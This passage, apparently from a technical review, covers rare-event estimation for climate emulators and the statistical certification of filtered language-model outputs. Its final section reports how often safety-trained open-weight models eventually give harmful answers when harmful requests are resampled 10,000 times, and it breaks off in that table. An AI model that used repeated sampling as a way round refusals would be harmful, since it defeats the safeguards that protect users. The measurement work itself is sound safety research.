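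Uncertainty fell only from 41% to 34%, despite six times as many detections. With equal weights, 38 detections would give an uncertainty of about 16%. An uncertainty of 34% corresponds to an effective sample size of about 9, so the uneven weights cancelled most of the benefit. Going from 41% to 34% is a 17% reduction in standard error, but NVIDIA's *Extreme Event Likelihoods with Guided Generative Models* reports 25% and the paper's conclusion reports a third.

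Plain sampling was also much faster. Guidance doubled the time per sample, extra steps for accuracy multiplied it by another 1.5, and the two backward runs multiplied it by another 11, for a total factor of 33. Reducing the counting error from 41% to 34% takes only about 1.45 times as many plain samples. Counting could therefore match the weighted estimate in less than a twentieth of the computing time.

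Counting takes more compute as events become rarer, so weighting should eventually become more efficient. If the weighted estimate's uncertainty stayed at 34% with the same number of samples, the two methods would take equal compute at a probability of about 1 in 18,000. That figure is optimistic because this uncertainty also grew with rarity, though more slowly than it did for counting. Manshausen and colleagues hope that a network trained to calculate the density in one step could reduce the slowdown to a factor of 2.

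The guidance should also target the event whose probability is being estimated. When the guidance targeted cyclones but the samples were used to estimate the frequency of strong winds, the weighted estimate was too high for wind speeds of 12 to 18 metres per second. Much of the total came from windy states without a cyclone, which the guidance was not designed to sample. The weighted estimate was closer to the plain one at 20 metres per second and above, where strong winds and cyclones nearly always coincide.

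### Why likelihood did not identify a record heatwave

Manshausen and colleagues also tried to estimate directly from a model how likely a real extreme was, using the Antarctic heatwave of March 2022, when the temperature peaked 39 °C above normal. They trained a smaller diffusion model on cBottle's surface temperatures south of 65°S and calculated the density it assigned to the ERA5 temperature fields.

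The model gave the heatwave a density typical of March. Across the record, density mainly followed the seasons and was highest in summer, when Antarctic temperatures vary less. It did not fall as the average temperature became more extreme. The model gave the heatwave a higher density with seas 2 °C warmer than usual than with seas 2 °C colder, which is the right direction, but warmer seas also raised the density of cold extremes.

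A likely reason is that the density describes the whole temperature field, while the heatwave is defined by the field's average. In a field of 1,000 independent standard normal values, an average five standard deviations above its mean has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, but it lowers the log density by only 12.5. Ordinary variation in the rest of the field changes the log density by about 22, so the extreme average is hard to detect from the density. The cyclone weights avoid this problem because they compare two densities of the same field, and most of the irrelevant detail cancels.

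### Weighting and resampling at every step

In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) calculate the weights during sampling instead of afterwards. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of weighted samples, called particles, through a series of steps and shifts computation towards the promising ones. In their method, DireSMC, these steps are the denoising steps of a diffusion model.

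Every particle starts as pure noise with a weight of 1. At each step, the method moves it with an added push towards the event. The push follows the slope of a reward $r_k$, which is roughly the logarithm of the chance that the finished state will pass the threshold:

$$r_k(x_k) = \lambda_k \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_k - \tau}{s_k}\right).$$

Here $\hat\phi_k$ is the quantity of interest in the denoiser's current prediction, such as a region's average temperature, $\tau$ is the threshold, $s_k$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The strength $\lambda_k$ starts at zero because predictions from almost pure noise are unreliable.

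The method then updates the weight. If the particle has moved from state $x$ to state $x'$, its weight changes from $w$ to

$$w' = w \cdot \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{Q(x'\mid x)} \cdot e^{\,r_{k-1}(x')\,-\,r_k(x)}.$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the probability densities of the move without and with the push, respectively. Both are Gaussians with the same variance, because the sampler adds fresh random noise at every step and the push only shifts the mean. Calculating $P/Q$ from these densities replaces the two backward runs. For instance, if the push moves the mean by 0.5 standard deviations and the noise adds another 1 standard deviation in the same direction, $P/Q$ is $e^{-0.625}$, or about 0.54.

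The method resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. Resampling tends to drop particles with low weights and copy those with high weights, and it then gives every particle the average weight. An optional step makes small random moves so that the copies differ.

The method divides each final weight by $e^{r_0(x_0)}$ and averages the results, counting particles outside the event as zero. Without resampling, the rewards cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the product of the ratios $P/Q$. The reward therefore steers the particles without changing the probability that their weighted average estimates.

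According to Theorem 1 in the paper, the estimate is unbiased for any number of particles or steps and any reward, even one that steers poorly. A single run can still be inaccurate, as with classifier weights. The theorem requires the optional random moves to preserve the intended distribution exactly, but with a trained network they do so only approximately. The main climate tests did not use these moves.

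Theorem 2 bounds the variance when there is no resampling:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \le \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(\frac{Z}{c\,p}\right)^2 (1+\chi^2) - 1\right].$$

$Z$ is the average of $e^{r_0}$ over unsteered samples, and $c$ is a lower limit on $e^{r_0}$ within the event. The ratio $Z/(cp)$ measures how closely the final reward matches the event, and equals 1 for the exact reward, where $e^{r_0}$ is 1 inside the event and 0 outside. $\chi^2$ measures how far the steered paths are from ideal ones. With this exact reward and no steering, $1+\chi^2$ equals $1/p$, and the formula gives the error of plain counting. With ideal steering and the smooth reward that DireSMC uses, the right-hand side can fall to about $3/N$ for any $p$.

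Subedi and colleagues conclude that the variance depends on the quality of the steering and not on rarity, although in practice good steering is harder for rarer events. In their tests on hot months without resampling, the effective sample size fell from 6% of the particles for a 1-in-1,000 event to 2% for a 1-in-100,000 event. With counting, the number of useful samples falls a hundredfold over the same range.

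They also compared DireSMC with the method of Manshausen and colleagues on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 58,000, and the same amount of computation, the spread between runs was 8% of the true value for DireSMC and 35% for the older method. The older method also had a larger bias, because running a sampler backwards in finite steps does not exactly retrace its path. With 50 steps and about 10% of samples reaching the event, the older method overestimated the probability by 43%. An error of that size would be hard to detect in the Miami experiment, where the uncertainties were 34% and 41%.

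Nobody has yet published a comparison for cyclones. DireSMC's reward formula is simplest for a linear quantity, such as a regional average, but a cyclone classifier's output is not linear.

### Hot and dry months in the Pacific Northwest

The climate tests used an existing emulator trained on simulations from MPI-ESM1-2-LR, a physical climate model. It generates monthly averages of temperature, humidity, rainfall and wind for a given level of global warming. Subedi and colleagues chose a region around the site of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and estimated the probability of extremely hot Julys at 1.5 °C of warming. These events are hot months rather than heatwaves in the usual sense, which can last only a few days and may not show up in a monthly average.

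The estimates were checked against about 9 million unsteered samples, which took around 370 hours to draw on one high-end processor. Each DireSMC run used 1,024 particles and 200 steps, and every test was repeated 16 times. The table shows the results for Julys that are both hot and dry.

| Probability of heat alone, and of dryness alone | Probability of both | Estimate divided by reference | Spread between runs | Speed-up over counting |
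|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 320 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 |

The largest speed-up, roughly 1,400-fold, is for months with a probability of 1 in 72,000. Counting needs about 11 million draws to reach an error of 8%. A DireSMC run needs 1,024 particles, each of which takes 7.7 times as much compute as a plain draw, so the run takes as much compute as about 7,900 draws. With only 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the speed-up is wide, from 854 to 2,551. The reference also contains only 125 such months, so its error is about 9%.

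Steering is slower than counting for common events but much faster for rare ones. For hot months, its speed-up over counting was 0.7 at a probability of 1 in 10, 34 at 1 in 1,000, and 1,246 at 1 in 100,000.

The method can also fail in a single run, and the average over runs may not reveal it. In one of the 16 runs on 1-in-10,000 dry months, the descendants of a few particles took over the population, and the estimate was 72% too high. Without that run, the spread of the estimates would have been 12% instead of 22%. When Subedi and colleagues halved the width of the smooth reward during most of the sampling, two of the 16 runs for hot months and two for dry months collapsed in this way. A user should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times, even though one run already gives an estimate.

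The share of hot months that are also dry falls from 31% at the 1-in-100 level to 21% and then 14% at the 1-in-10,000 level in the table. Subedi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results for hot and dry months as a sign that the dependence strengthens as events become rarer. The joint probability is 31 times what independence would give at the 1-in-100 level and 1,384 times at the 1-in-10,000 level. But this ratio can grow even as the link weakens, because the joint probability under independence shrinks rapidly.

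The temperatures in these tests are also nearly Gaussian. At this level of warming, July is on average 2.6 °C warmer than the pre-industrial July average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, and the 1-in-100,000 July is 7.1 °C warmer. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives about half the correct probability for a July that warm. The results are good evidence that DireSMC can estimate small probabilities, but they do not show how it performs on heavy-tailed quantities.

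Another experiment kept the temperature threshold fixed and varied the global warming. The estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million without warming to 1 in 6,800 at 1.2 °C and 95% at 4 °C. These figures imply that 1.2 °C of warming made the hot July about 140 times more likely. Attribution studies use such comparisons to estimate how much climate change has altered the chance of an event. Large reference samples confirmed the estimates at 1.5 °C and above, but no such samples were available for the cooler climates. At zero warming, a reference estimate with a 5% error would require around 100 million draws.

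### Which probability the estimates describe

Both methods estimate the probability of an event under the emulator. In Theorem 1, "unbiased" refers to the distribution that the sampler produces with its trained network and finite number of steps. If a hot month has a real probability of 1 in 1,000 but appears only once in 100,000 emulator samples, DireSMC will correctly estimate the emulator's probability as 1 in 100,000, with a small error bar. Using more particles will shrink the error bar but won't correct the hundredfold underestimate.

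For the Pacific Northwest, the emulator may also differ from the climate model it learned from, and that model may differ from the real climate. The 9 million reference samples came from the emulator, so they can't be used to check for either difference.

Manshausen and colleagues prove that the average absolute error in the emulator's log density is at most $K + \sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the emulator's, a standard measure of their overall mismatch. Rare states hardly affect this average, just as they hardly affect the usual training loss. If the emulator's density were a hundred times too low for all states in an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average error would rise by less than 0.0001.

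One way to keep an emulator's errors out of the probability estimate is to use the emulator only for steering. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an emulator's forecasts to choose which runs of a physical climate model to continue. A poor forecast can waste computing time, but the probability still comes from the physical model. In tests on heatwaves with PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model, the method was up to about 100 times faster than plain simulation, while standard rare-event sampling did not produce the rarest events. The estimates still depend on how well PlaSim represents real heatwaves.

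### What the historical record can check

Comparing the emulator's output with past weather can reveal errors that the weights cannot, because the weights reproduce whatever frequency the emulator has. The originally published version of cBottle produced too few cyclones near Miami at every threshold. Manshausen and colleagues then switched to a version whose parameters are a running average taken during training, and its cyclone frequencies agreed with ERA5.

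The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because cBottle learned from ERA5 and the classifier's stated training period covers every September in the comparison except the last. The match therefore shows mainly that the emulator reproduces its training data. Comparison with the record also revealed the problem that the new version fixed, so the record is no longer an independent test. The match does not extend to wind speed, because strong winds near Miami were still less frequent in the emulator's output than in ERA5, which matters for estimating storm damage.

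Only five ERA5 states met the strictest cyclone threshold. Even if they were independent, five occurrences would be compatible with a true frequency from about a third to 2.3 times the observed one. They are probably not independent, because ERA5 states are taken every six hours and one slow storm can account for several.

The record is too short to check the emulator's probabilities for much rarer events. A September has 120 six-hourly states, so an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per state occurs about once in 830 Septembers. A record of 39 Septembers would most likely contain none. If the states were independent, finding none would rule out only probabilities above about 1 in 1,600, at 95% confidence. Comparison with the record would therefore not reveal an emulator that made the event 60 times too rare.

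## Filtering outputs and certifying what remains

Language model systems often check outputs with a program that tests whether they are well formed, a set of tests for computer code, or a second model that looks for harmful content. When an output fails, the system can draw another or abstain (decline to answer). Both are post-hoc corrections. An exact test can confirm that a simulated state conserves mass, but no such test exists for truth or harmlessness, so the failure rate after filtering has to be estimated statistically.

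### Why retries help least on the hardest inputs

Suppose that an output for input $x$ fails the check with probability $\pi(x)$ and that repeated tries are independent. All $k$ tries then fail with probability $\pi(x)^k$. If every input failed half the time, eight tries would all fail on $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, of inputs. But some inputs are harder than others. If the failure probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the average is still one half, but eight tries all fail on a much larger share of inputs:

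$$\int_0^1 \pi^8 \, d\pi = \frac{1}{9} \approx 11\%.$$

Most of the remaining inputs are ones the model almost never gets right. A ninth try would fail on 90% of them, and reducing the unresolved share to 0.4% would take 255 tries.

Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, gives a more general result. If the failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of inputs on which all $k$ tries fail is

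$$\frac{B(\alpha+k,\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For large $k$ this falls like $k^{-\beta}$, a power law, whereas it would fall exponentially if all inputs were equally hard. The even spread is the case $\alpha = \beta = 1$, in which doubling the number of tries only halves the unresolved share.

Zhang tested this on a small language model that translates sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. A program checks whether each output is well formed, for example whether every reference points to something that exists. The table shows the results for 1,132 test sentences and three sizes of training set.

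| Training examples | One sample fails | All eight samples fail | Expected if all inputs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| 1,256 | 33% | 2.5% | 0.015% |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.4% | 0.000004% |

The share of sentences left unresolved was 13 times the expected value for the weakest model and more than 100,000 times for the strongest. A beta distribution fitted to the first four samples predicted the results for eight reasonably well, but nobody has tested it beyond eight. With 600 training examples, the model failed all eight tries on 18.9% of the longest quarter of sentences and 6.2% of the shortest quarter. With the full training set, only five sentences remained unresolved, all of which had also been unresolved with 600 examples.

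When the check is a set of formal rules, the system can apply them while the model writes. Zhang's method always keeps a known valid way to finish the output, and accepts the model's preferred next word fragment only if a valid ending still exists. It produced a valid output for every sentence. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the correct translation, it scored 76.5 with 600 training examples, compared with 69.6 for choosing among eight samples. With the full training set, the scores were 92.0 and 91.8, so choosing among eight samples was nearly as good once few hard inputs remained.

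Zhang's check covers only form, so a valid output can still be a wrong translation. With such an imperfect checker, retries can make the accepted outputs worse. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time on easy inputs and 99% of the time on hard ones. The checker passes every right answer and, by mistake, a tenth of the wrong ones. If the system tries once and abstains after a rejection, about 2.3% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it retries until something passes, about 10% are wrong, because it eventually answers every hard input, including the many it would have left unanswered after one try. On a hard input, each try produces a right answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer that passes 9.9% of the time, so about 91% of the answers that pass are wrong.

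### How much a model can answer by abstaining

Abstention has a limit that depends only on counting. Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of cases correctly and the system answers a share $c$ of them. Even if it chose perfectly which cases to answer, the answered cases could not include more correct answers than the model has. Their accuracy is therefore at most $p/c$, and to reach an accuracy of $t$ the system can answer at most a share

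$$c \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

A model that is right 5% of the time can answer at most 10% of cases at 50% accuracy. Better confidence scores cannot raise this limit, because they only affect which of the model's existing answers are kept.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied this limit to the diagnosis of rare diseases. They gave language models lists of clinical findings from published patient records and asked for a ranked list of diseases. Their sample of 2,000 records included 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than about one person in 100,000. Seven of the eight small open-weight models tested ranked the correct disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases. For ultra-rare diseases, the eight models did so in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. If they had to be right in half of the ultra-rare cases they answered, they could therefore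 answer at most 1.5% to 9.2% of those cases.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave a random correct diagnosis higher confidence than a random wrong one about 90% of the time, even on ultra-rare diseases. But it got only 4.3% of the ultra-rare cases right, and its accuracy was only 16% even in the 16% of cases where it was most confident.

The limit is much less restrictive for stronger models. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the correct disease first in 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases for which it returned an answer, so it could answer at most 45% of them at 50% accuracy. The limit also depends on what counts as success. All eight small models fail the test for 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases, but only four fail if the correct disease may appear anywhere in the top five.

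A system can pass the test without reaching the target. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so with perfect selection it could answer 2% or 3% of them and always be right. But the 2% to 3% of answers it was most confident in were right only about 11% of the time.

When abstention cannot help, a different predictor sometimes can. Jiang and colleagues' simple program, which compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles, ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases. However, some of the profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. That figure already excludes findings that only the patient's own publication supports, but a stricter exclusion lowers it to 5.2%, so the program's real advantage is uncertain.

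A system that can meet its error target may still have to abstain on many cases. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The detector had to abstain on 51% of cases to stay within its stated error limit.

### Certifying a failure rate

A certificate is a statement that a failure rate or loss lies below a stated bound, with stated confidence and under stated assumptions. The simplest one comes from a test without failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

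$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Certifying a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Claiming a lower failure rate from the same tests requires an assumption about failures outside the test set.

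The $3/n$ bound applies to the combined probability of all failures, not separately to each kind that a test missed. Suppose there are a million possible flaws, and each appears in an output with probability $10/n$, independently of the others. A given flaw is absent from all $n$ outputs with probability about $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, so we expect about 45 flaws never to appear. Each of these has a probability more than three times as large as $3/n$. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) proves that, when the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound on the probability of the most common unseen kind can depend on the sample size and confidence level alone. A developer who has found and fixed ten kinds of failure therefore cannot use $3/n$ as a bound for each of the others.

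The tests must also be new to the system. Suppose a team tries 100 combinations of prompts and filter settings on the same 100 test cases, and each combination has a true failure rate of 5%. Each combination has about a 0.6% chance ($0.95^{100}$) of passing every test. If the combinations fail independently, the chance that at least one passes every test is about 45%. If one does, the team would report a failure rate below 3% for a system that fails 5% of the time.

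To avoid this, the team needs a calibration set of fresh data not used to train the model or fit the correction. The team should run the whole pipeline on this set, including the prompts, the checker, the retries and the rule for abstaining. A certificate for the model's raw outputs, or for a single filtered try, does not cover the outputs after retries. In the example with hard and easy inputs, retries raised the error rate among the answers from 2.3% to 10% without any change to the model or the checker.

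Checking results repeatedly as data arrive causes the same kind of error. In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) simulated this for a clinical model that estimates the risk of a rare outcome. They calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals for 40 types of patient at 20 points during data collection. In 76% of runs, at least one interval excluded the true value. With intervals wide enough to allow for all 800 intervals being checked, this happened in 0.4% of runs.

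Synthetic data cannot replace fresh cases. Foo and Chang point out that records generated from the observed data contain no new independent information about the true risk. The same applies to test prompts that another model writes to imitate real ones. These prompts may well reveal failures, but a thousand of them do not count as a thousand more real prompts in the bound.

### Conformal risk control and selective risk

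Most pipelines make some errors on the calibration set, and the user has to decide how strict the filter should be. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the strictness that guarantees a limit on the average loss. Let $\lambda$ be the strictness, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$. The loss must lie between 0 and a known maximum $B$, and must never rise as the filter gets stricter. The method takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

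$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. The term $B$ is the worst possible loss on that unseen case.

For example, let the loss be 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With 999 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the filter must be strict enough to leave at most 49 wrong answers, because $(49+1)/1{,}000$ is 5%.

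The guarantee relies on exchangeability: every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Suppose we also knew the loss on the new case and chose the smallest strictness $\lambda^*$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases was at most $\alpha$. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is at most $\alpha$. The actual rule uses $B$ in place of the new case's loss, which can only make the filter stricter and so cannot raise the expected loss.

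Exchangeability fails if users change their questions after calibration, or if attackers look for prompts that get past the filter. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) argue in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* that generating text one word fragment at a time also violates it. This is true of the fragments within an answer, but a filter usually accepts or rejects whole answers, which can still be exchangeable if their prompts are drawn independently.

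A limit on wrong answers per case can also be weaker than it sounds. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% limit, since it gives a wrong answer to 5% of all questions. Users who receive an answer usually care about selective risk, the error rate among the answered cases. Selective risk can rise as the filter gets stricter, so the argument above does not apply to it.

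A selective-risk bound instead uses only the calibration cases that the system answers to set an upper limit on its error rate. If the system answers 500 cases and makes 10 errors, the observed rate is 2% and the exact 95% upper bound is about 3.4%. A user who compares 20 thresholds on the same data can divide the allowed 5% chance of a mistaken certificate by 20, which raises each upper bound. The selective-risk bound holds for at least 95% of possible calibration sets, whereas conformal risk control limits the average loss over calibration sets, so a particular set may give a filter that exceeds the limit.

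Such bounds require many cases when the system is only slightly better than the target. Jiang and colleagues used the gap between the scores of their program's two top diseases as a confidence measure. On the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, the program was about 81% accurate. They estimate that certifying 80% accuracy with 90% confidence would take about 2,660 answered cases, and so about 26,600 patients, since the program answers only a tenth of cases. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 answered cases. The 80% target needs more cases mainly because an error rate of 19% is hard to distinguish from one of 20%.

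They also found that the cases were far from independent, because a program that recognises one patient's disease tends to recognise it in other patients too. They estimate that their answered cases, which cover 207 diseases, are equivalent to only about 270 to 320 independent ones. They then calibrated the threshold on some diseases and tested it on others, with a method that accounts for this clustering. The error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of the random splits, depending on the settings. With ordinary random splits of patients, the figure was 13% to 23%. The test on new diseases is more realistic, because a hospital will see diseases missing from any calibration set it could collect.

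Akter and colleagues report that their certificate lets language models answer 77% of questions with a 2% error rate, averaged over eight data sets. Their confidence score measures how much more probable the model makes its words than a generic baseline does. But their published formula sets the threshold from the average score on the calibration set and the estimated spread of the scores. It uses neither the target error rate nor labels showing which answers were correct. A bound on the average score does not by itself bound the error rate, so the 2% is better read as a test result than as a guarantee.

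### Averages that hide a failing regime

A regime is a recognisable group of cases, such as questions in one language or patients with one kind of disease. A guarantee of 95% average success can hold even if a regime that makes up 5% of cases fails every time, provided all other cases succeed. Conformal risk control does not rule this out, and neither does the zero-failure bound when the regime is small. For example, after 3,000 tests without a failure, the overall failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a particular regime, only about three of the tests came from it, and three successes can only bound that regime's failure rate below 63% with the same confidence.

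Foo and Chang found such a problem in US records of infant deaths. They fitted a model to a sample of 300,000 births from 2013, including 1,660 babies who died within their first year, and asked whether each baby's predicted risk was clearly above or below 5%. The model met a readiness rule based on the whole population after about 141,000 births. At that point, the decision was uncertain for only 1.3% of all babies, but for 57% of those who might need a referral, meaning babies whose risk the model could not yet place below 5%.

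The usual performance measures did not reveal the problem. On births from the following year, the model assigned a higher risk to a random baby who died than to a random survivor 85% of the time, and its predicted risks were about right on average. A stricter rule, which considered only the babies who might need a referral, still had not certified the model after all 300,000 births. Foo and Chang stress that their confidence bands are deliberately wide, so a method with narrower bands might need fewer births.

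The direct solution is to certify each regime separately, with calibration cases from that regime. Showing that the failure rate in a regime is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. If the regime makes up 5% of traffic, a random sample would need about 6,000 cases to include that many, but a developer can often collect the 300 deliberately. Separate certification also prevents good results in a common regime from masking failures in a rare one.

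However, a separate threshold for a regime works only if the system can recognise that regime before it answers. A threshold for ultra-rare diseases would be of little use in the clinic, because doctors do not know that a patient has one before diagnosis. Thresholds for children, or for patients with few recorded symptoms, are possible.

There is also a limit to how finely the cases can be divided. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome on an individual input do not shrink to zero, however large the sample, unless we assume something about how that probability varies between inputs. If each new prompt is unique, we can't infer anything about it from results on other prompts unless we assume that similar prompts behave alike in some way.

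### Why expected loss needs a limit on losses

All the certificates so far concern losses with a known maximum. A failure rate has one automatically, because each case counts as either 0 or 1. But some failures cost far more than others, and users often want to know the expected loss. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and causes a loss of 1 billion dollars. It adds 10,000 dollars to the expected loss of every case. Yet 10,000 independent tests miss it with probability

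$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%.$$

The test results then match those of a system in which the event cannot happen. More tests do not solve the problem in general, because the event could be rarer and its loss larger. With a million tests, an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million and a loss of 100 billion would add the same 10,000 to the expected loss and go unseen just as often.

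The general result comes from Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain it in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*. Suppose we assume only that the average loss is finite, and we test whether it lies below some value. If the test wrongly returns yes at most 5% of the time, it also returns yes at most 5% of the time when the average really is below that value. Ignoring the data and returning yes at random in 5% of cases would do equally well.

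*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof that no confidence interval of finite length can be valid for the expected loss under every distribution. Suppose the loss is 0 with probability $a^{1/n}$, for some $a$ close to 1, and a large value $u$ otherwise. All $n$ tests then show a loss of 0 with probability $a$, whatever $u$ is. The expected loss is $u(1-a^{1/n})$, which can be made any positive number by choosing $u$. An interval that is right 95% of the time must therefore usually include that number when all $n$ losses are 0. Since this holds for every positive number, the interval cannot have finite length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states as a theorem that an interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean has infinite expected length.

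The problem also affects computer simulations in which drawing a sample takes little compute. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) gives a similar example for simulated systems, where an event of probability $\tau$ and value $v/\tau$ adds $v$ to the average. Expected shortfall has the same problem because it is an average over the worst cases. In the billion-dollar example, the event adds 1 million dollars to the expected shortfall at the 1% level.

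The severity of errors is a separate problem from selective risk. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety weighted by severity, because it counts every error equally. A filter with an error rate of 2% may have removed mostly harmless mistakes.

### What restores a useful bound

Capping the loss makes certification possible again. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the Bahadur–Savage result does not apply when all values must lie in a known finite range. If no loss can exceed $B$ and $n$ tests show no loss, the expected loss is at most about $3B/n$ with 95% confidence. With a cap of 1 billion, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of about 300,000, and certifying an expected loss of at most 10,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests. With a cap of 1 million, 10,000 clean tests give a bound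 of about 300.

When some tests do show losses, a standard bound due to Hoeffding adds a margin to the observed average:

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 tests and a cap of 1 billion, the margin is about 12 million. It is this wide because it allows for the most variable losses possible under the cap. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance instead and can be much narrower when large losses are rare. They still depend on the cap, because a sample that missed the rare event also has a misleadingly small variance.

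Conformal risk control depends on $B$ in the same way. With 10,000 calibration cases and a loss cap $B$ of 1 billion, the term $B/(n+1)$ alone is about 100,000. The method therefore cannot certify a lower limit on the average loss, even for a filter with zero loss on every calibration case.

The cap must limit the actual losses, not just the values used in the calculation. Replacing every loss above 1 million with 1 million makes the formulas valid, but the certificate then covers only the reduced losses. A spending limit on a language model that places orders is a real cap if another system enforces it. An insurance contract is also a real cap for the insured, although the insurer still bears the rest of the loss.

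Where no cap exists, a user can make an assumption about the tail, such as a limit on the variance. Zhu and Duchi caution that there may be no credible limit when losses are highly skewed or heavy-tailed. A power law with an index below 2 has infinite variance, and both estimates of the index for European weather disasters were well below 2.

Zhu and Duchi develop tests that give valid lower bounds on the expected loss, assuming only that losses are never negative. Such tests can show that a system's expected loss is above an acceptable level, but they cannot show that it is below that level.

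The other common approach is to assume a model that links rare cases to common ones. Foo and Chang's main simulations, published in September 2026, show how much data this can still require. They studied clinical prediction rather than generators, but the problem of learning from few events is the same. They simulated patients with five measured characteristics and an outcome that affects 2% of them, and assumed a logistic model. In this model, each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the outcome, so every patient provides information about every other.

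The aim was to decide which types of patient have a risk above 10%. The rule applied only to patients who might need a referral. It required a clear decision for at least 90% of them, and a confidence band no more than 10 percentage points wide for 90% of them. Foo and Chang compared four ways of fitting the model over 1,000 runs.

| Patients | Average number of events | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|
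| 500 | 10 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0% |
| 8,000 | 160 | 0% |
| 64,000 | 1,283 | 99.3–99.4% |

All four methods gave similar, stable estimates after about ten events, long before any run was ready for certification. A developer who relied on that stability would have stopped far too early.

These certificates are valid only if the logistic model is correct. In another test, the true risk also depended on the square of one characteristic, and the fitted model left out that squared term. The rule still issued certificates in 96% of runs, and each of those runs included at least one wrong decision. On average, the errors affected one in 60 types of patient. More data would not have corrected them, because the confidence bands narrow around the best logistic approximation rather than the true risk.

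## Forecasting rare language-model failures from a small test

A popular language model may answer billions of prompts a day, far more than any developer can test. Forecasting its rarest failures from a test of 1,000 prompts therefore requires assumptions about failures that did not appear in the test.

A language model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on another. Each prompt $x$ therefore has its own probability $p(x)$ of getting a bad answer. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every prompt gets a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, or that one prompt in 10,000 always gets a bad answer and the others never do. Testing a handful of prompts thousands of times each would reveal failures in the first case but almost certainly miss them in the second.

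If the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, the probability of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

For 100,000 prompts this is about 99.995% in both situations, so a developer has to look for both.

### Bad answers that appear after thousands of tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often a model eventually gives a harmful answer when the same request is repeated. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, with no text added to get around the models' safeguards. They put each request to five safety-trained open-weight models and drew 10,000 answers per request. For comparison, they drew one "greedy" answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next word fragment. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful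 answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

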